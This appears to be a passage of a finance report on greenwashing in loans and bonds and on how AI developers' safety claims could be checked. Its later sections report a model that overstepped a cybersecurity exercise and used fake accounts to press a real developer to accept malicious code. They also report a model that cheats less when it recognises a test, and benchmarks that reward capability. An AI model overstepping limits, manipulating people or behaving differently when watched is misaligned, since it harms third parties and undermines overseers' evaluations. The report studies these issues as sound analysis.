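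Each paper contains a test that supports this explanation. When Sohel and colleagues left out all loans with a sustainability label, the effect of the score changed only from 10.64 to 9.62 basis points. Alves and colleagues found that sustainable tranches had an average spread of 198 basis points, compared with 281 for ordinary ones. Most of this 82-basis-point difference seems to come from the borrowers, as those with sustainable tranches had better credit ratings. The difference disappeared when Alves and colleagues paired each of 417 sustainable tranches with an ordinary tranche of similar size, maturity and rating that the same company had borrowed in the same year.

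The result is less consistent with the finding that borrowers pay extra fees for the label. Alves and colleagues use a price that already includes fees. In their full sample, sustainability-linked loans cost more than ordinary loans, but the difference was not significant in the same-company pairs. The evidence that a label brings no discount is therefore stronger than the evidence that companies pay for it.

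The size of the discount for a high score is also uncertain. The estimate is 8.69 basis points for US borrowers and 74.03 for European ones. The European estimate comes from only 518 loans and is half the typical spread. In that model, companies that could cover their interest payments more easily paid wider spreads, which is the reverse of normal loan pricing. The calculation also multiplies a percentage effect by almost 20 points of score, and compounding it properly gives about 58 basis points. European rules on sustainability reporting may well lead banks to give the scores more weight, as Sohel and colleagues argue, but the true difference from the United States is probably smaller than the estimated one.

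More importantly, evidence that banks reward high ESG scores does not show that they penalize exaggeration. Sohel and colleagues use LSEG's scores, which may partly reflect how well a company reports, so banks may be rewarding some companies for the quality of their reporting.

### Banks with an image to protect

Banks may also reward borrowers with high ESG scores to improve their own image. Huang, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *The ESG washing in banks*, found that banks with poor ESG scores gave borrowers with good scores lower spreads, longer maturities and fewer covenants, and asked for less collateral. These banks' share prices generally rose on the deals. Huang and colleagues conclude that the banks were using respectable customers to improve their own reputations.

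A more innocent explanation is that companies with good scores may prefer to borrow from banks with good scores, so other banks have to offer them better terms. In either case, part of the 10.64 basis points may reflect what the bank gains from the customer rather than how safe the loan is.

A bank that lends to improve its image also has less reason to check whether the borrower deserves its score. Unless someone exposes it, an inflated score makes the bank's portfolio look as good as an accurate one would. The bank also asks for fewer covenants, so it gives up some of the regular information that would let it detect the inflation later.

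An earlier version of *Who benefits from sustainability linked loans* (Du, Harford and Shin, 2026) found that banks also attracted more deposits after making these loans, while borrowers' ESG performance did not improve. *Financial Innovation via Sustainable Lending* (Kleymenova, Li and Li, 2025) found that multinational banks, especially the largest arrangers of syndicated loans, are more likely to offer sustainability-linked loans than banks that focus on their home market. These banks also have the most experience investigating large companies, so inexperience is unlikely to explain why so many labels are vague.

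Some banks exaggerate their own environmental records. Giannetti, Jasova and colleagues (2024), in *"Glossy Green" Banks*, compared the environmental disclosures of euro-area banks with confidential records of their lending. Banks that put more emphasis on sustainability lent more to polluting companies, and did not charge them higher rates or demand faster repayment. The loans did not fund a move to cleaner technology. The banks were reluctant to drop existing polluting customers, particularly those in financial trouble. A long relationship gives a bank private information about a company but can also make the bank unwilling to act on that information.

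The contrast with lenders that committed to science-based targets may exist because those lenders accepted a specific target for their emissions. A bank can write warmly about the environment in its annual report without accepting any target.

### When banks charge for what they know

Banks do respond to bad conduct once it has become visible and costly. Sohel and colleagues cite research in which US banks charged companies with social responsibility problems 7 to 18 basis points more. They also cite work in which banks reacted to damaging incidents with wider spreads, smaller loans and stricter terms. Al Sharmah finds that banks began to charge greenwashers more after the Paris Agreement, which fits this pattern because the agreement made hidden environmental damage more likely to cost the borrower money.

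But the sustainability targets in these loans are often weak and unrelated to the borrower's risk, according to work by Aleszczyk, Loumioti and Serafeim (2024) that Kim and colleagues cite. A bank that learns a company will miss such a target has learned almost nothing about whether the company will repay.

Even when a false claim affects repayment, the bank may have more to lose by objecting. Suppose a bank keeps $100 million of a five-year, $500 million loan to an AI developer and discovers that the developer runs only half the safety tests it claims. If the bank thinks this adds 8 basis points a year to expected losses, it expects to lose an extra $400,000 over five years. If it also hopes to earn $10 million from the developer's share sale, and objecting creates a 5% chance of losing that business, the expected loss from objecting is $500,000, so the bank may prefer to say nothing. If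 the missing tests instead add 200 basis points a year, the bank expects to lose an extra $10 million on the loan and has a strong reason to raise the price or refuse to lend. Private information is therefore most likely to affect the spread when the risk to repayment is large, the bank keeps much of the loan and it earns little else from the borrower.

A bank can also protect itself without raising the spread, by asking the developer for collateral, shortening the loan or adding a covenant that requires regular safety reports. A private fund that lends against AI chips may not need to investigate safety if the chips would cover the debt. A comparison of spreads would show no penalty in these cases, just as it would miss the smaller loans to AI washers in China. Loan contracts are often private, so outsiders might never learn whether the bank had detected the exaggeration, even if the loan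 was tied to AI safety targets, so long as the developer kept those targets secret.

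## Green bonds: whether labels and outside checks earn a lower yield

Banks learn about a borrower's environmental record in private and may not disclose it. A company that sells a green bond makes its claim in public, and most issuers also pay an outsider to check it. Comparing green bonds with similar ordinary bonds therefore tests whether lenders will accept a lower yield for a verified claim. Investors call this reduction in yield the *greenium*.

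### What the issuer promises

A green bond normally has the same credit rating and rank in bankruptcy as the issuer's ordinary bonds, so it carries the same credit risk. But the issuer says it will spend the money on environmental projects, such as a wind farm or an energy-efficient building.

That statement usually has no legal force. Curtis, Weidemaier and Gulati (2023), in *Green Bonds; Empty Promises*, examined the terms of more than 1,000 green bonds that companies, cities, governments and international bodies issued between 2012 and 2022. They found that investors had no way to enforce the green promises, which grew weaker over the decade. In a 2021 bond, the Hungarian government states that it is "under no legal obligation" to spend the money as it intends. A company that raises money for a wind farm and builds a gas plant instead does not default, and its bondholders cannot demand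 their money back. They usually cannot do so either if the company stops reporting on its projects or the outside reviewer withdraws its opinion, according to IFLR's *Critical challenges facing the green bond market*.

Curtis and colleagues interviewed more than fifty lawyers, bankers, investors and officials. Many opposed legal liability for broken green promises because they thought it would raise costs and destroy the market. Hunt (2026), in the *Illinois Law Review*, argues that enforceable remedies could instead earn green bonds a lower yield (a "greenium"), and considers the objection that issuers seem to have broken few green promises so far.

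A green bond is no safer than the same company's ordinary bonds, so any greenium must come mainly from investors who value the green claim itself. The greenium is therefore a fairly direct measure of what a claim is worth when it doesn't affect repayment.

### Finding a bond's twin

To measure the greenium, researchers need to know what the company would have paid on an ordinary bond. Wollny and colleagues match each green bond with two ordinary bonds from the same issuer that share its currency, rating and rank in a bankruptcy. Since the maturities rarely agree exactly, they draw a straight line between the two ordinary yields. If a company's seven-year green bond yields 4.02%, and its six-year and nine-year ordinary bonds yield 3.95% and 4.25%, a seven-year ordinary bond should yield

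**3.95 + (7 − 6) / (9 − 6) × (4.25 − 3.95) = 4.05%**

The greenium is then 3 basis points, before an adjustment for how easily the bonds trade and how much their yields fluctuate.

This method works only for companies that sell bonds often. Caramichael and Rapp (2022), in *The Green Corporate Bond Issuance Premium*, a Federal Reserve paper, wanted to include smaller issuers too, so they estimated a regression across the whole market:

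**spread at issue = α × green + bond traits + market conditions + issuer-and-year effect + error**

The variable "green" is 1 for a green bond and 0 for any other, so a negative α is a greenium. The issuer-and-year effect removes whatever a company's bonds share in a given year, so in practice α depends on companies that sold both kinds of bond in the same year. Other companies' bonds help estimate how maturity, size and other traits affect spreads.

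Both methods miss any benefit that spreads to the whole company. Suppose a company's first green bond lowers the yield on all its debt from 4.50% to 4.42%. The green bond and its ordinary twin then have the same yield, so the measured greenium is zero. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Pope, Wang and Xu found that spreads on 1,832 ordinary bonds from 73 US companies narrowed by about 8 basis points after the issuer sold its first green bond, and did not narrow again after later ones. Credit default swap rates stayed the same, so investors apparently did not think the companies had become less likely to default. Instead, socially responsible funds bought more of the companies' ordinary bonds.

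Caramichael and Rapp looked for the same benefit in the prices of new bonds and found none. The two results are compatible if the benefit goes to investors who already hold the bonds and does not carry over to the company's next bond sale.

### Eight basis points, mostly for banks

Caramichael and Rapp compared 1,169 green bonds with 129,043 ordinary ones that companies sold between 2014 and 2021. The green bonds had spreads about 8 basis points lower, or roughly 5% of the average spread. On a $1 billion bond, that saves the issuer about $800,000 a year before certification and reporting costs.

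Green bonds had no clear yield discount before 2019. The discount was about 14 basis points in 2019, 9 in 2020 and 8 in 2021. European funds that specialise in green bonds were growing quickly at the time, and the European Union was adopting rules that required funds to disclose how sustainable their investments were. Caramichael and Rapp could not establish that the rules caused the discount, but they found signs of strong demand. The third of green bonds that attracted the most orders relative to their size had a discount of about 17 basis points, and they detected no discount for the rest. A company has a limited number of green projects to finance, so when orders are high it is easier to cut the yield than to sell more bonds.

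Most of the benefit went to borrowers who already had easy access to money. Yields were about 10 basis points lower for investment-grade issuers and about 9 lower for banks. The estimates for junk-rated issuers, unrated issuers and every other industry were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among bonds in US dollars, foreign companies received a discount, but American companies received no measurable one. These group results are rough. For example, there is evidence that banks received a discount, but not that most other industries received a smaller one. Still, an American AI developer that sells dollar bonds at home would belong to a group for which the label had no measurable benefit.

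### Buyers who check the issuer

*Environmental score and bond pricing*, a European Central Bank paper by Fornari, Pianeselli and Zaghini, suggests that investors consider the issuer's environmental score as well as the green label. It matched 2,589 green bonds with 12,103 ordinary bonds sold in the same year and currency by issuers from the same country and industry, with similar ratings, sizes and maturities. Green bonds had yields 16 basis points lower when the issuer had no environmental score from LSEG, and about 33 basis points lower when its score was in the top third. A middling or poor score did not change the 16-point discount.

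This is one of the few results in which investors seem to check a company's claim against its record. They pay more for a green promise from a company with a good record, but they do not penalize the same promise from a company with a bad record. The extra 17 basis points are uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 33. LSEG's scores may reflect the quality of a company's reporting as well as its conduct.

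The 16 basis points may overstate how much the label lowers the yield. Fornari and colleagues compare different issuers, so they can pair a careful company that sells green bonds with a careless one that does not if the two share a rating and industry. Fricke and Meinerding (2025), cited in their review of earlier work, compared green and ordinary bonds from the same euro-area issuer and found a greenium of only about 3 basis points. Part of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from differences between issuers rather than from the label.

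### What an outside check adds

Before a sale, an issuer can hire a reviewer to judge whether its plans meet a voluntary standard, such as the Green Bond Principles of the International Capital Market Association. Some issuers go further and obtain a certificate from the Climate Bonds Initiative, a non-profit organisation. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether these checks lower the yield. The table gives yields relative to ordinary bonds, in basis points.

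| Study | Prices | Comparison group of green bonds | Bonds with an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caramichael and Rapp | At issue, worldwide | No outside review: −9, could be zero | −8 |
| Fornari and colleagues | At issue, worldwide | All green bonds: −16 | −25 |
| Dryden and Pulieri | In trading, Asia | Issuer's own label only: above zero | −12 |

The row from Fornari and colleagues covers issuers with no environmental score. Investors know least about these issuers, so they can learn the most from a certificate.

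Caramichael and Rapp found no significant difference in yield between the 800 bonds with an outside review and the 229 without one. They also found no significant difference between bonds that paid for new projects and bonds that only refinanced old debt, though only new projects can reduce emissions further. They conclude that a bond has to be "green enough" to enter a green fund's portfolio, and that credibility beyond that point does not lower its yield further. Reviews may also have become too common to distinguish issuers, since 78% buy one, just as a safety policy that is easy to write does not distinguish careful AI developers from careless ones when both publish one.

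Dryden and Pulieri found a much larger difference in a study of 2,753 green bonds in Asia. They attribute the penalty on self-labelled bonds to fear of greenwashing, particularly in China, and cite an estimate that about half of Chinese green bonds may not meet international standards. A certificate is worth more where investors can learn so little from the label alone. But companies choose whether to seek certification, and those that expect to fail may not apply. Investors may therefore be demanding higher yields from self-labelled issuers because of other weaknesses that the matching did not capture.

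The type of review and the type of issuer also seem to matter. *The value of external reviews in the secondary green bond market* (2022) found that reviews worked as a signal for financial companies, with second-party opinions, in which a specialist firm assesses the issuer's plans, working best. Outsiders may find a bank's green bond especially hard to judge without a review, because the bank lends the money to other companies.

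### The discount disappears

Wollny and colleagues tracked 1,349 green bonds and matching ordinary bonds as they traded from 2020 to 2024. The average green bond yielded 6.4 basis points less than its match in 2020 and 6.4 more in 2024. Only the lower yield in 2022 and the higher yield in 2024 were statistically significant. The reversal also appeared among the 122 bonds with data for all five years, so new companies entering the market did not cause it.

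The label mattered little for most bonds, despite these averages. Before any adjustment for ease of trading, the median yield difference between a green bond and its twin was less than 1 basis point in every year. A minority of bonds with large differences must therefore have produced much of the change in the average.

Wollny and colleagues think investors turned against environmental investing in general. Until 2022, green bonds from companies with high ESG scores had lower yields relative to their twins, but afterwards the score made almost no difference. This change is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence for it is weak. The Nordic ESG Lab at Copenhagen Business School gives more ordinary reasons: companies issued enough green bonds to satisfy the funds that wanted them, better reporting left investors less to discover, and higher interest rates turned investors' attention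 back to credit risk.

Secondary-market prices do not show what yields companies paid on new green bonds in 2024. But a fund that could buy an existing green bond at a higher yield than a matching ordinary bond had little reason to accept a lower yield on a new one.

### Emissions that cost the investor but not the company

Investors can also judge a company by its emissions. Kim and Pouget studied 4,744 ordinary bonds of 334 US companies between 2005 and 2022 and found a penalty in trading, but not at issue, of 5.62 basis points for each standard deviation of emissions relative to revenue. When they estimated both markets together and assumed that other traits affected prices equally in each, the effect at issue was about a quarter of the effect in trading and still not distinguishable from zero.

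If the trading penalty applied to new debt, a high emitter would pay an extra $562,000 a year on a $1 billion bond.

Companies may issue bonds when their finances look unusually good, which could hide a penalty for high emitters at issue. Kim and Pouget therefore also compared new bonds with the same company's older bonds trading on the same day, and the difference between new issues and trading remained. They link it to uncertainty about how much investors will care about the climate in future, which widened high emitters' spreads more in trading than at issue.

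This result is somewhat at odds with the 8-basis-point greenium that companies received at issue. One possible reason is that a green fund can recognise a label in the short time a bank takes orders for a new bond, whereas working out what a company's emissions mean for an ordinary bond takes analysis.

Chan and Wan found that likely greenwashers spent 50% less on the environment than low-risk issuers, but their green bonds were only 20% smaller. Large investors still bought more of these bonds when the company was also bad at cutting emissions. Such a company pays more to avoid each tonne of carbon, so spending less can help its profits, and Chan and Wan conclude that these investors put short-term returns first. If that is right, better information about greenwashing could lead some investors to lend more to the companies responsible.

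When these companies could not sell more green bonds, they often turned to green loans, so banks took on the risk that bond investors had declined.

### Paying for a missed target

The issuer of a sustainability-linked bond can spend the money on anything, but it must pay a higher coupon, the bond's regular interest, if it misses a stated target. The target and the penalty are public, unlike the terms of many sustainability-linked loans.

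A lower starting yield on such a bond is not necessarily a reward for good behaviour, because investors are also buying a chance of extra interest. Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers (2024), in *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds*, estimate from market prices that issuers had on average a 14% to 39% chance of missing their targets. With a penalty of 25 basis points, the expected extra interest is

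**14% to 39% × 25 = 3.5 to 9.8 basis points**

for each year after the target date. Once Feldhütter and colleagues allowed for this, the label itself was worth only 1 to 2 basis points. They conclude that companies choose targets that are easy to reach. They also found that investors paid less for these bonds, on average, than the penalties would add up to, so an issuer could not expect to profit by taking the discount and then failing.

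Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024) report in *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that companies cut emissions about 7 percentage points a year faster than other companies after issuing these bonds. The penalty for missing an emissions target may have encouraged the cuts, but a company that already planned to close its coal plants would also be more willing to accept a target.

The best-known failure is Enel's. The Italian electricity company, the largest corporate issuer of these bonds, promised to reduce its direct emissions from power generation to 148 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2023. The actual figure was 160, down from 229 in 2022 and 365 in 2017, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector*. Enel had made 205 of the promised 217 grams of cuts since 2017, or 94%, but any miss triggered the full penalty.

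In April 2024 the coupons on ten bonds rose by 25 basis points. Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* puts the amounts at €5.75 billion and $4.75 billion, so the yearly cost was

**0.25% × €5.75 billion + 0.25% × $4.75 billion ≈ €14.4 million + $11.9 million**

or about $27 million in total. TwentyFour Asset Management estimated the cost over the bonds' remaining lives at €83 million, too little to make a material difference to Enel's credit. The consequences went beyond these ten bonds, because the interest rate on more than $26 billion of Enel's debt, including loans, depended on the same target, as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

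In October 2023 the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a research group, called it "highly unlikely" that Enel would meet the target, according to Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event*. When Enel confirmed the miss, spreads on the affected bonds still narrowed by 10 to 20 basis points relative to its other debt, according to MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB): SLB Step Event* (2024). If those spreads were calculated from the old coupons, a complete surprise would have narrowed them by about 25 basis points, which implies that investors had priced in only about 20% to 60% of the coupon increase despite the warning.

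The holders of these bonds made money because Enel missed its emissions target. The extra payment helps investors whose other holdings suffer when emissions stay high, but it gives bondholders no financial reason to press the company to meet its target. Enel reported its emissions accurately, but a company that falsely reported 148 grams would have avoided the penalty unless someone checked the figure. The quality of the measurement therefore matters more than the size of the penalty.

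### When verification lowers the yield

Investors can more easily give credit for a check when they know what it covers. Since late 2024 issuers have been able to use the European Green Bond label, which requires an outside review, standard reports and spending on activities that the European Union classifies as green. Leung's *EU Green Bond Standard* (2026) reports that issuers sold more than €22 billion of these bonds in little over a year. It is still unclear whether the common standard lowers yields. ABN AMRO's *EuGBs outperform regular green bonds* argues that it does, but only 27 such bonds existed at the time. In Wollny and colleagues' data, which run only to the end of 2024, green bonds from EU issuers had higher yields relative to their twins than green bonds from elsewhere, despite Europe's stricter rules.

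A check is also more believable when the checker would suffer for getting it wrong. The evidence is indirect and comes from underwriters, the banks that sell new bonds to investors. Kim and Pouget found that emissions affected the yield at issue more when the lead underwriter had a strong reputation. A bank that sells bonds every month needs the same investors to come back, so it has reason not to sell them bonds that will soon fall in price. A green bond reviewer faces less pressure because the issuer is its client and bondholders usually have no claim if the review proves worthless. Auditors of AI developers would face the same conflict if the developers chose and paid them.

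Even a strict outside review lowers a bond's yield only if investors care about the result, and their interest varies over time. Fornari and colleagues found that the greenium for high-scoring issuers rose to about 44 basis points when newspapers reported more than usual on uncertainty over climate policy. A company that sells a ten-year fixed-rate bond at such a time keeps the discount for ten years, while one that passes the same checks two years later may get no discount.

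## How an AI developer's safety claims can be checked

A credit analyst can check an AI developer's safety claims mainly against the developer's own documents, press reports and the results of a few outside tests, whereas a green bond reviewer can at least visit the project being funded, such as a wind farm. To repeat the greenwashing studies for AI, researchers would have to turn these documents, reports and test results into a measure of safety work. A developer could score better on most of the obvious measures without making its systems any safer.

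### Frameworks and later changes

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and set out what the developer will do if a model acquires them. An analyst can save each version and compare it with the next. A panel of experts also reviews the frameworks twice a year for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have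 built a lasting alternative.

A developer can narrow the gap between its claims and its work by withdrawing a promise, even though doing so may increase the risk to its lenders. Suppose it has promised to stop training any model that passes a danger level before safeguards are ready. If it deletes the promise in March and a model passes the level in April, it can keep training that model without breaking a promise. An analyst should therefore also compare the developer's conduct with the promises it was making when the lender bought the bond.

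Some changes may be improvements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. A new threshold can be stricter or looser, so the analyst has to read both versions. Vague wording makes this harder. The index's reviewers complain that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds. If a developer never defined "significant" help to a weapon builder, outsiders would struggle to prove that a model gives it.

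### A pledge with a number

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means the computing power of its chips. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing about six people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to that amount. Managers repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024. Tech Brew cites a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

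Even this pledge was hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. It also covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing capacity when it makes such a promise, and its capacity then triples every year. If it gives safety research 20 units a year, the share falls from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth. If it gives 5 units a year, the share falls from 5% to 0.2%. The developer could argue in both cases that it had kept its promise.

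OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general rather than to this one team. That reading lets a developer get closer to its target by reclassifying existing work. No outside body regularly collects figures on how developers divide their computing power. Lenders learned about OpenAI's shortfall ten months after the promise, from press reports that cited anonymous sources.

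### Reports, papers and staff

Developers usually publish a safety report when they release a major model. An analyst can count the days between the release and the report, but a prompt report may still leave out the important results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that all 16 companies they examined had published what their models could do, which also helps to sell the models. OpenAI had the highest overall score but had published too little about its models' limitations to earn the point for disclosing them.

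A report published on release day can also come too late, because developers often use a new model internally before they sell it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread.

Safety papers are easy to count, but the label "safety" is applied loosely. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that researchers often treat a paper as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher wrote it, even when it differs little from research on making models more capable. A developer could therefore report more safety papers by moving researchers to its safety team, without changing what they study.

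Nobody publishes a regular count of safety staff, though journalists report notable departures. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers, including cofounder John Schulman, who had left OpenAI after the two heads of its Superalignment team resigned. Departures can reveal a problem, but an analyst cannot take a former employee's silence as reassurance. Kahn reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never enforced the clause and would change it.

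### Tests by outsiders

Outside tests are harder for a developer to shape, though it can still choose lenient testers or limit their time with a model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 models since late 2023 and plans to report on trends regularly. The UK government says the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but protection still varies across companies. The first trends report combined the results of many models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), so a lender could use it to assess the industry as a whole but couldn't tell which developer had the weakest protection.

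In August 2026 the institute also published results about a single named model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from a cybersecurity exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were switched off.

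A lender needs this kind of unflattering evidence, but simply counting such incidents would be misleading. Anthropic would score worse for letting the institute test its model than a developer that had no recorded incidents because it refused all outside testers.

### What the scorecards measure

The AI Safety Index, which has had four editions since November 2024, combines many of these observations. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence came from public documents and developers' survey answers up to 3 June, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed.

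Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies once, on eight voluntary commitments to the White House that most of the companies made in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and gave a point for each only if the company itself had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. The average company earned 53% of the points. Only four companies appear in both scorecards.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | White House items documented by end of 2024 |
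|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 83.3% |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | C (2.01) | 76.7% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 66.7% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of the top two companies. That is weak evidence of agreement, because two unrelated rankings of four companies would match at least this closely one time in six. OpenAI leads the second scorecard by only one item out of 30. The two people who scored the companies initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, or about seven per company, and settled these with their co-authors.

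In the index, too, a small difference in score can change a developer's letter grade, so an analyst should use the scores rather than the letters. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, missing a C+ by 0.02 points. Assuming all seven experts counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if one of them had graded it a single step higher throughout.

Companies can improve both scorecards by publishing more. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern information sharing. All nine developers have a better grade there than for existential safety, which covers preparation for catastrophic loss of control. The best grade for existential safety is a D+, according to the Future of Life Institute. Five companies answered the index's survey for the first time in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).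 A developer that starts answering may gain points for work it was already doing.

In the White House study, companies that make no audio or image models got points for watermarking. The average score for securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of these companies may protect their weights well but keep the details secret for good reason.

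Neither scorecard directly measures overstatement. A developer that claims nothing and does no safety work would get an F in the index without overstating anything, and the best-graded developer could still fall far short of its claims if it promises a great deal. The White House study comes closer because it checks companies against their own commitments. But all 16 made nearly the same commitments, so differences in their scores come from what they did or published. If low scorers paid more to borrow, poor safety work alone could explain the difference.

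The index's reviewers write that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. A researcher would still have to turn this judgement into a number.

### When capability passes for safety

Developers also report their models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. In 2024 Ren and colleagues examined whether these scores measured anything different from general ability. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

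About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench, which researchers used to measure how well a model's answers suit human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with capability, higher than the average correlation of 0.68 among ordinary capability tests. More capable models tended to do slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, and much worse on benchmarks that penalise knowledge useful for building weapons.

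Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* when a developer presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model, see its score on a safety benchmark rise from 70 to 80, and announce a safer product. The announcement may be true, since a more capable model can make fewer harmful mistakes. But the higher score is not evidence that the developer did any safety work, and the same model may be more useful to a criminal.

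Later research found further problems with tests of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each as safe or unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them and is right π of the time, so it scores

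**2π / (1 + π) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69**

This beat 5 of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The benchmarks also ranked the same models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it correctly labelled only 4% of them. AgentHarm gives a high safety score to any model that fails at harmful tasks, so a weak model can look safe without refusing anything.

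Lenders would have even fewer models to compare. With seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between these two benchmarks, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, even if nobody intended this, so an honest developer can publish a misleading result. A factory's emissions, by contrast, do not change because someone is measuring them. Volkswagen's diesel cars did run cleaner during official tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

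*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that its author calls very tentative. Given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt also described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

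Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise, including in real use. If it recognises a share q of a developer's tests, the developer will measure

**q × 7% + (1 − q) × 34%**

If q rises from one half this year to nine tenths next year, the measured rate falls from 20.5% to 9.7%. The developer would report that cheating had halved, although customers would see no change.

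Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledges that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its newer model Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little or nothing about how this changed the model's behaviour. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute also disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed the test. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

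An analyst might prefer to count what a developer does, such as the tests it arranges and the people it employs, because these counts do not depend on how a model behaves under test. However, they are easier to inflate.

### A score for two developers

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each have 1,000 research staff. An analyst counts the safety claims in their public documents and, as in the greenwashing studies, calculates each developer's gap by subtracting its standardised safety work from its standardised claims. Alder's claim count is 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above the industry average, and Birch's is 1.0 SD above.

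| Measure of work | Industry average (SD) | Alder | Birch | Alder's gap | Birch's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff, % of research staff | 6 (2) | 9 | 5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| New models that outsiders test before release, % | 50 (20) | 30 | 80 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both measures, equally weighted | | | | 1.25 | 0.5 |

Birch appears to exaggerate if the analyst counts staff, but Alder does if the analyst counts outside tests. Changing the ESG rating agency can reverse a ranking in the same way. When the work score combines both measures, Birch has the wider gap only if staff numbers carry more than two thirds of the weight.

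Suppose lenders charged for these gaps at the rate Taddeo and colleagues estimated for environmental ones, about 9 basis points after tax for each unit. Under the staff measure, Birch would pay about 14 basis points more than Alder, or $14 million a year on $10 billion of debt. Under the testing measure, Alder would pay about 27 basis points more than Birch, or $27 million a year on the same debt.

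Birch could also improve its figure without doing anything new, by reclassifying as safety staff the 40 engineers who train its models to give answers that people prefer. Its safety staff would rise from 5% to 9%, and its gap on that measure would fall from 1.5 to −0.5, below Alder's.

Part of the problem is that the claims score covers every kind of safety claim, while each measure of work covers only one. The analyst could instead compare each promise with the work it describes. Suppose both developers promised that outsiders would test at least three quarters of their new models and that safety staff would make up 8% of researchers. Alder would have broken the testing promise, and Birch, before its reclassification, would have broken the staffing promise. A lender would still have to judge which broken promise is more likely to lead to a default.

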